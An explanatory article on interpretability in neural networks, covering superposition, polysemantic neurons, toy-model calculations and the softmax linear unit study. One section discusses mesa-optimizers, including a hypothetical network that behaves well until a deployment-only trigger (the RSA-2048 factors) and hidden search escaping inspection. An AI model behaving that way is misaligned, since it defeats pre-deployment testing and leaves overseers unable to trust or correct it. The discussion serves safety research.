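# Interpretability constraints, superposition and hidden complexity in neural networks

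## Features, neurons and the worry about hidden search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's scores on examples. People design the training procedure and decide what counts as a good score, but they do not write the resulting computation, and nothing in ordinary training favours a computation that a person could follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this computation from the weights and the values the network calculates between input and output.

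Most of this research studies networks as they are after training. In a smaller part of it, researchers alter the architecture or add a penalty during training to make the network easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, calls this interpretability by design. Any single change of this kind is an interpretability constraint. Several constraints have made the part of the network that researchers inspected much clearer, but it is harder to check whether they made the whole network simpler.

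### The parts of a transformer

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given point is called an activation vector. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in $d$-dimensional space, so much of the field's vocabulary is geometric. In the simplest kind of layer, a matrix of weights multiplies the incoming vector, a fixed offset shifts the result, and a nonlinear function then transforms each number separately. One popular nonlinearity, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each coordinate of such a layer's output is called a neuron.

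The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token gets its own vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that vector as a residual stream, a running total from which every layer reads and to which it adds its output. If $h$ is the stream on its way into one block of the network, the block does this:

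$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the stream before each layer. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

The first term, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position in the text, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds there, and adds the mix to the stream at the current position. The second term is the feedforward layer, or MLP, and it treats each position separately:

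$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. The matrix $W_1$ typically maps the stream to four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and $W_2$ maps the result back down. The stream is therefore narrow relative to the number of neurons that use it. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, there are a hundred times as many neurons below as the stream has dimensions, and a hundred times as many above. All of them pass information through the same few thousand numbers.

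### Which axes mean anything

In theory, a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as coordinate 17, has no fixed meaning. We can multiply the stream $h$ by a rotation matrix $R$, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ too, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WR^\top$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, each layer now receives $WR^\top R h = Wh$, exactly what it received before. The model behaves identically, but coordinate 17 now holds something else.

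The same rotation trick fails inside a feedforward layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$. ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that belong to one. A privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask whether single neurons mean anything, but does not guarantee that they do.

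Experiments largely support the claim about the residual stream, with one exception. Tim Dettmers had noticed that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This should not happen if the axes are arbitrary, since a strong feature should then spread thinly over all the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a model were such outliers. They then rotated every matrix of a trained model in the way just described, and its test loss of about 3.02 barely changed. They also trained new models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the heavy outliers disappeared from the stream.

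By elimination, they provisionally concluded that the likely source was Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special. Normalization can also produce outliers, since many transformers learn a separate gain for each coordinate, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, but the outliers persisted in the 2023 experiments even though a single gain had replaced the separate ones. Training therefore does produce outliers along the axes of the stream, but the network does not appear to need them.

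A more recent result shows how arbitrary the axes can be. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m that differed only in their random starting points. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Applied to another copy, it reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single fitted rotation, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. The rotations between copies were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Seventy million parameters is tiny by current standards, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to frontier models.

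### Polysemantic neurons, with and without superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). An observer may be able to decode a property from the activations even if it plays no part in the output, so Barez and colleagues require that intervening on a feature should change the related behaviour. Beyond this, the definition is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions in their 2022 paper and did not commit to any.

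One hypothesis about the format of features is that they are mostly directions in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation vector is $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$. Much evidence supports this as an approximation, but there are known exceptions.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Most neurons in large language models are polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Polysemanticity and superposition are different things, although people often use the words interchangeably, and a small drawing can show why they differ.

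A neuron can be polysemantic even when there is no superposition. On a graph with neuron 1's activity on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical, a dot marks where both neurons idle, each at some positive value. An arrow of length one, pointing up and to the right from the dot at 45 degrees, represents French. When the text is French, both neurons rise by 0.71. A second arrow of length one, pointing down and to the right at 45 degrees, represents chess. When the text is about chess, neuron 1 rises by 0.71 and neuron 2 falls by the same amount. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it rises for both French and chess, which are unrelated. But the arrows are at a right angle, so activity measured along the French arrow gives the amount of French, unaffected by chess. There is no superposition because the two features fit in two dimensions without overlapping. They just aren't aligned with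 the neurons' axes, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

If we add a third feature, "capital letters", the plane has no direction left at right angles to both arrows. If the new arrow lies along the horizontal axis, a text in capitals will register as 0.71 of French and 0.71 of chess even when it contains neither. This error is called interference. Respacing the arrows can reduce the largest errors, but rotating the page cannot remove the interference. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it is useful only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed it happening in small artificial networks built for the purpose.

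Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues stress that neither polysemantic neurons nor the success of sparse autoencoders establishes it, since sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. They also cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Whether superposition occurs matters to anyone designing a more readable network. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, encouraging them to align with individual neurons could make the neurons easier to interpret without any loss, but if there are more features than neurons, alignment cannot give every feature its own neuron.

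### Why anyone worries about search

People want readable networks partly out of curiosity and partly for debugging. AI safety adds a more specific motive, the worry that a network may be running a hidden search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. It is called the base optimizer, and its objective is the base objective. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective.

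The mesa-objective is whichever objective happened to produce good scores in training. Nobody writes it down, and it may differ from the one the designers had in mind. Their example is a network that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the network may competently head for the red objects.

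By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. Observing a network's behaviour therefore cannot settle whether it is a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the algorithm that the network as a whole carries out, not to a smaller agent inside it.

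Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of why training might favour such an algorithm. Suppose the environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs its own strategy, and training can supply a total amount $P$ of optimization. Building a network that performs an amount $x$ of search whenever it runs uses up $f(x)$ of the total. Training must spread the remainder over all $N$ situations, while the network can aim its own search at whichever situation it is in. Each situation then receives

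$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Each added unit of run-time search takes away $f'(x)/N$, so adding more is worthwhile as long as $f'(x) < N$. Search becomes more attractive as the environment becomes more varied. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the model's simplifying assumptions as questionable, and it could give no example of a dangerous mesa-optimizer. Since then, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have analyzed a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* presents it as a concrete case of a mesa-optimizer.

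Hubinger and colleagues also argue that pressure toward simple solutions may favor search, because general instructions for solving mazes are shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. They count sparse connections among the sources of pressure toward simplicity. If they are right, a constraint that makes a network easier to inspect could also make it more likely to contain the search that inspectors are looking for. Poor inspection would then be riskier, though that would not be a reason to avoid the constraint.

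Daniel Filan's 2020 essay *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* proposes building networks so that someone could see a search of this kind. Filan wanted developers to be able to check a system before they deploy it, and suggested that models "could be regularised for transparency during training", ideally with little or no loss of performance. The essay also explains that testing might not be enough, because a mesa-optimizer could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored at the time. Developers could not include those factors in training or testing, so they would not see the bad behaviour before deployment.

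A commenter on the essay doubted that the check was affordable. Researchers had by then spent years on a single image classifier and were perhaps getting close to understanding it. The commenter guessed that even if the effort grew only in proportion to network size, an understood system would cost about a hundred times as much as an opaque one.

### Relocation, removal or payment

Suppose a developer trains a network under an interpretability constraint, reads the part that has become legible, and finds no search in it. How reassuring this is depends on what the unread parts contain. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting a search process to sit in a distinct, clearly separable module. A process that is spread out could lie partly or wholly outside the legible region. For any interpretability constraint, then, we need to know what happened to the complexity that is no longer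 visible where the constraint applies. Complexity here loosely means the number of features and interactions that a full account of the network's computation would have to include.

In relocation, complexity moves from the constrained part of a network to another part. Barez and colleagues warn that local constraints may not remove the incentive for superposition. They infer this from the softmax linear unit, an activation function that made many neurons easier to interpret while other features remained at low amplitude.

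In removal, the network does the same task equally well at the same size, but with less total complexity. This is the hoped-for outcome, and it is possible only if the ordinary network had complexity it did not need.

Sometimes an interpretability constraint really does remove complexity, but the model becomes less accurate, larger or more computationally demanding. The reply to Filan gave an example from speech recognition, where the task was to pick out one class of consonants. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, a neural network scored about 0.95 and a readable decision tree about 0.75.

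A single constraint can produce a mixture of these, and a rise in the number of readable neurons does not show which of them happened, or whether any did. Turning the features onto the axes, as in the drawing with French and chess, would produce the same rise without changing the complexity. To separate the cases, an experimenter has to compare networks of equal size and performance, and look outside the constrained part.

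Many of these constraints are called sparsity, a word used for three different quantities. Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature appears in the data, so it depends on the task rather than the network. Base64, for example, is uncommon in ordinary prose whatever network processes it. Activation sparsity is how few units are active on a given input, and weight sparsity is how few connections are nonzero. A network can have activation sparsity without weight sparsity if nearly all its weights are nonzero but only a handful of neurons respond to any one sentence. Labels in the literature can mislead. What Barez and colleagues call "feature-sparse training" concerns activation sparsity, and the "sparse connections" of Hubinger and colleagues are weight sparsity. Feature sparsity lets a network use superposition with less interference, whereas researchers impose activation and weight sparsity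 in the hope of reducing superposition.

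## Why networks pack more features than dimensions

Ordinary training doesn't reward superposition directly. If networks use it, they probably do so because it lowers the training loss, and a constraint that discourages it has to overcome that advantage. The advantage is hard to measure in a language model because nobody has a full list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves in small artificial networks, known as toy models.

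### The toy model

The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent ($x_i = 0$) with some fixed probability, and when it is present its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the $n$ numbers into a vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

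The matrix $W$ has one column per feature. Column $W_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the compressed vector, and its length shows whether the network represents the feature (about 1) or ignores it (about 0). To read a feature back, the network measures $h$ along the same direction, adds an offset $b_i$, and applies the ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

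$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Importance represents how much a feature would help with a real task. A floppy-ear feature, for example, would have high importance for an image classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

One experiment used five features of different importance and two dimensions. When all the features were present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network can therefore leave a feature out, give it its own dimension, or store it in superposition.

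A version of the network without the ReLU never used superposition, however rare the features were. For that linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result to show what training trades off:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Once a linear network has used all its dimensions, the increase in the second sum always outweighs the decrease in the first. The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference. If the French and chess directions point opposite ways, a purely French text gives a negative reading for chess, which the ReLU turns into a correct zero.

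### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, can be solved by hand. Each feature's "direction" is then a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when present its value is uniform on $[0,1]$. The importances are 1 and $r$, with $r$ at most 1, and the biases are zero.

The network could give the whole dimension to the first feature, with $W = (1, 0)$. The first feature then comes out exactly right and the second always reads as zero. The average squared value of a feature is $p\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = p/3$, so dropping the second feature costs

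$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{rp}{3}.$$

Alternatively, the network could store the features as opposites, with $W = (1, -1)$. The compressed vector is then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. Errors occur only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. The stronger feature then comes out too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the weaker one comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values, whose average square is $\int_0^1 m^2 \cdot 2(1-m)\,dm = 1/6$. The cost is

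$$L_{\text{super}} = \frac{p^2(1+r)}{6},$$

and superposition is cheaper whenever

$$p < \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. When features are present 5% of the time, the loss is 0.0017 from dropping the second feature and 0.0005 from superposition. When they are present half the time, the loss is 0.017 from dropping it and 0.046 from superposition, so dropping is better. The threshold rises to 0.67 if the second feature is half as important as the first and falls to 0.02 if it is a hundredth as important.

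The loss from dropping the second feature is proportional to $p$, while the loss from superposition is proportional to $p^2$. Superposition therefore has the lower loss if the features are rare enough, however unimportant the second feature is. Without the ReLU, storing the two features in opposite directions would produce an error whenever either was present. The loss would be $p(1+r)/3$, which is always more than the loss from dropping the second feature.

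If the network always ends up with whichever of these two options has the lower loss, the change between them is abrupt. As $p$ falls past 0.18, the weight on the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. The loss stays continuous but its slope jumps, which in physics is the mark of a first-order phase change. To test whether training behaves this way, Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times the first's, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each combination and discarded the worst. Their map of the results had distinct regions for the three outcomes, much like the map they calculated from formulas of this kind.

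The hand calculation considers only two ready-made solutions, so it makes the change look cleaner than it is. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found that the best weights could differ from the ready-made ones, and that in part of the map they changed gradually from one solution to the other. He also found a third solution, which he called "confused", where both weights are about $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the network stores a blend of the two features. If the features are equally important, the blend has an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. The simple threshold predicts that equally important features will be stored as opposites at any $p$ below 1, but the blend has a lower loss than that once $p$ exceeds $4/7$.

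Adding a bias also changes the threshold, because the network can then output a dropped feature's average value instead of zero. At $r = 0.1$, this lowers the threshold from 0.18 to about 0.16. The distribution of feature values has a larger effect. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same case with features that are either on or off. Two such features cancel completely when they coincide, so for equally important features, superposition beats dropping one only below $p = 1/2$.

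The error that superposition adds also depends on how often the features occur together. If they coincide with probability $q$ instead of $p^2$, the condition becomes $q/p < 2r/(1+r)$. At $r = 0.1$, storing the second feature opposite the first is worthwhile if the first is present in fewer than 18% of the cases where the second is. Features that never coincide can share a dimension without adding error. In the toy experiments, features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together were at right angles when the model had enough dimensions.

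### Sharing out a limited number of dimensions

Comparing arrangements by hand quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of budgeting instead. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it takes up:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

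A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and each of the five features in a regular pentagon has $2/5$. The capacities add up to at most $D$, the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had already defined this quantity and called it "dimensionality". In their larger toy models, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, though they suspected that some of this geometry was specific to the toy model.

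If more capacity for a feature never makes the loss worse, the best network uses all its capacity. It divides this capacity so that the marginal gain, the reduction in loss from a little more capacity, is equal for all the features that share dimensions. Some features are so important that their marginal gain is still above this common level when they have a full dimension, so their capacity stays at the maximum of 1. Others are so unimportant that even their first bit of capacity would reduce the loss more if it went to another feature, so they get none. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the network.

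Whether features share dimensions depends on whether capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the last, the network does best by spreading capacity across features. If returns increase instead, it does best by fully representing one feature before starting another, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The answer depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the features, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. If $k$ is 3 or less, there is no superposition. Above 3, the best capacity for each feature is

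$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $D$. Features more important than $\lambda$ get a whole dimension, features less important than $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get nothing, and those in between share. Rarity raises the kurtosis. For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and then uniform around zero, $k = 9/(5p)$, so sharing starts when $p$ falls below 0.6. At $p = 0.3$, the most important feature that shares can be up to 2.5 times as important as the least important one. At $p = 0.05$, the ratio is 17.5.

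When two features compete for one dimension at $p = 0.05$, the formula gives the second feature 31% of the dimension if it is half as important as the first, and 4% if it is a tenth as important. Below about 6% of the first's importance, it gets nothing. This change is much more gradual than in the two-feature calculation above. Scherlis and colleagues found a large region in the original toy model where capacity stayed near 1/2, the value for an opposite pair. In their own model, the change was abrupt only when features were common. Other networks may therefore lack the sharp border between superposition and its absence that gave Elhage and colleagues reason to hope designers could push a model entirely out of superposition.

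The two models also differ in how they group features that share dimensions, which affects how readable a network could be. The original toy model tends to form many small groups, each at right angles to the rest, so with a suitable choice of axes, each neuron responds to only a few features. The squaring network puts all such features into one large group, where every neuron responds to many features whichever axes we choose. Since the groups depend on the architecture, Scherlis and colleagues suggest that changing it could be a way to control how polysemantic a model is.

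### Thousands of features, some rarer than others

Real networks have far more features than the two in a pair or the five in a pentagon. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were present on average, and varied the number of dimensions $m$. In narrow networks, the features split into one group that the network represented and another that it ignored, even though all of them were equally important and equally common. As the networks got wider, the ignored group shrank continuously, and it disappeared above a critical width. At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

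The critical width comes from the same comparison as before, between dropping a feature and keeping it. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to $p$, regardless of width. Keeping it exposes it to noise from all the other features that happen to be present. If $\bar E$ is the average number of features present, the cost of keeping a feature divided by the cost of dropping it is roughly $(\bar E/m)\log(n/\bar E)$, up to a constant. The two are comparable at a width of about

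$$m^* \sim \bar E \log\frac{n}{\bar E}.$$

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, whereas giving every feature its own dimension would take 10,000. The number of dimensions needed depends far more on how many features are active at once than on the total. Guo and colleagues also show that a network without superposition is never the best one when features are equally important, rare and independent, because we can always add another feature opposite an existing one. The gain is proportional to $p$ and the interference to $p^2$, as in the two-feature case.

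Natural features vary enormously in frequency, but in the two-feature calculation, a feature's own frequency does not affect whether it is worth storing. If the two features have frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, dropping the second gives a loss of $rp_2/3$, and storing it opposite the first gives a loss of $p_1p_2(1+r)/6$. Both losses are proportional to $p_2$, so of the two frequencies, only $p_1$ affects which loss is smaller.

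Larger networks treat rare features worse than frequent ones. When Guo and colleagues made feature frequencies fall off as a power law, the rarest features were the last to be represented, and fitting them all in took a wider network. Frequent features took up more room and suffered less noise. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale. When they made one of five features arranged in a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. A plausible reason is that directions in a crowded space cannot all be opposites. Some overlap positively, so the network sometimes reads a feature as present when it is absent. A rare feature is nearly always absent, so it causes about as many false readings as a common one but is useful much less often.

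*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) points the other way, reporting that small networks trained on features of equal importance but different frequency dropped the most frequent ones. A commenter, Jake Ward, guessed that if these features were present in nearly every input, the bias was approximating them. This is plausible because, for a feature that is always present, outputting its average value cuts the loss from dropping it from 1/3 to 1/12, so giving it its own direction helps much less. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, only about ten features in 10,000 were present at a time. Jain had no explanation for the effect and did not find it when importances varied.

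### Evidence from language models

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is part of the reason. They used a toy model much like the original, with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights toward zero. Strong weight decay suppressed superposition, and a reversed version, which pushed every feature's vector toward length 1, encouraged it.

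With little superposition, the loss was roughly the total frequency of the features that the network ignored, so how fast it fell with width depended on the data. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, theory predicts that doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the loss was proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, so doubling the width halved it. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions and failed only when frequencies fell off very steeply. When many vectors of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least about $1/m$, and the error comes from these squared overlaps. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss, which is the most direct demonstration in this work of how a constraint against superposition would hurt performance.

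Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's final matrix as that feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. After subtracting a part that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

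This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Over fifty thousand tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Tokens are also not the features that interpretability researchers most want to find inside a model. The agreement on loss is more informative, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the part of the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection between superposition and scaling, but that its mechanism has yet to be established.

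A stronger test would vary the width while keeping the task fixed. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment of this kind, in which Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width, the narrow networks' loss plateaued at a level the researchers attribute to dropped features. The critical width followed the same formula, $\bar E\log(n/\bar E)$.

Another line of evidence comes from counting features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that since these features vastly outnumber the model's dimensions, they must overlap. That follows if each entry is a feature the model uses. But the researchers chose the dictionary's size, and about 65% of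 the entries in the largest one never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get an entry. This resembles the toy models, where rare features come last, but it reflects the dictionary's capacity rather than Claude's.

Features may also overlap for reasons other than a shortage of room. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use the angles between important features to encode how those features are related, rather than keeping them at right angles. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with human ratings. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because room is short from features that share them because of real structure in the data. In toy models by Prieto and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues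 review, correlated features help to reconstruct one another. If much of the overlap in language models reflects such relationships, a constraint that forced features apart would discard useful information along with the interference, and widening the network would not by itself remove the overlap.

Elhage and colleagues found it easy to remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing the size of the activations in $h$, but the network then dropped its less important features and its loss rose. They expected a large increase in loss in language models, which store information about people mentioned less than once in a million tokens. Other toy networks have reached monosemantic solutions with no increase in loss, and computing with features in superposition takes more room than storing them, so the increase may vary considerably with the task. Given the same trade-off, Liu and colleagues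 suggest that developers should instead encourage superposition, so that smaller models can match the performance of larger ones.

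## The softmax linear unit and the features it hid

Shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, many of the same researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition in real language models by changing the nonlinearity in the feedforward layers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported that many more neurons became easy to interpret and that the models performed as well as ordinary ones. They also found signs that the networks still used other features, which had become harder to see.

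### How the function favours single neurons

Many transformers use a nonlinearity called GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a GeLU neuron multiplies its input by a fraction that depends only on that input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which calculates the fractions for all the neurons in a layer together. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

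$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron reduces the outputs of the others. With four neurons, for example:

$$(4,0,0,0) \to (3.8,\,0,\,0,\,0)$$
$$(4,1,4,1) \to (1.9,\,0.02,\,1.9,\,0.02)$$
$$(1,1,1,1) \to (0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25)$$

SoLU leaves a strong feature almost intact if it lies along one neuron's axis, but shrinks a feature that is spread over several neurons, even if the two start out equally strong. For example, the inputs $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ both have length 2, but their outputs have lengths 1.42 and 0.5. Features aligned with neurons therefore have more influence on later layers, which creates pressure during training to align them.

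A neuron needs a larger input to dominate a wide layer than a narrow one. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and all but one have an input of zero, the remaining neuron keeps about 1% of an input of 4 and about 98% of an input of 12.

### The LayerNorm that restored performance

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the cost was high. The models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the larger ones suffered more. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU. This is a standard operation that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. (It usually also has a learned gain and offset, which don't matter here.)

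With the LayerNorm, performance recovered. The researchers trained models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size. In most cases the loss differed by about 0.01, where losses ranged from 1.6 to 3. On specific tests, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no overall trend.

The researchers had added the LayerNorm hoping it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from an unwelcome effect, the LayerNorm letting superposition through in small activations.

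A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a feature is spread over four neurons as $(1,-1,1,-1)$. SoLU turns this into about $(0.44,-0.06,0.44,-0.06)$, which looks weak. These numbers have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25. When the LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, it recovers the original $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The LayerNorm can restore a spread-out feature in this way if the feature raises some neurons and lowers others, but it can't restore every pattern. For example, $(1,1,1,1)$ comes out as all zeros, because its entries don't differ from their mean.

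The general reason is that multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its LayerNorm, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both the mean and the standard deviation scale with the vector. For a given token, the denominator of the softmax is a single positive number that all the neurons share, so it cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

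A network that used $x\,e^x$ instead of SoLU would therefore compute the same outputs and train in the same way. In $x\,e^x$, each neuron's value depends only on its own input. The softmax was meant to make neurons suppress one another, but this suppression affects only the values between the SoLU and the LayerNorm, which are the values the researchers inspected when they judged the neurons.

The exponential in the numerator exaggerates differences between neurons, so inputs of 4 and 1 produce outputs in a ratio of 80 to 1, with or without the denominator. The combined function may therefore still encourage some features to align with neurons, but it no longer weakens a spread-out feature that is present on its own. Rescaling by LayerNorm also complicates the study of pruned circuits in sparse transformers, which a later section covers.

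### The blinded study

To test whether the neurons had become more interpretable, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm with ordinary models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They chose 60 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, one of the researchers, who did not know which model it came from, spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated it, typically 20. The researcher marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

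In models of 1 to 40 layers, the researchers judged about 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models interpretable, and about 60% of those in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of each comparison is about 9 percentage points. A gain of about 25 points at four sizes is very unlikely to be luck, but the gain of 9 points at 64 layers could be. The researchers did not know why the largest model benefited less. They suggested that its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes, or that something about very deep models weakens the effect of SoLU.

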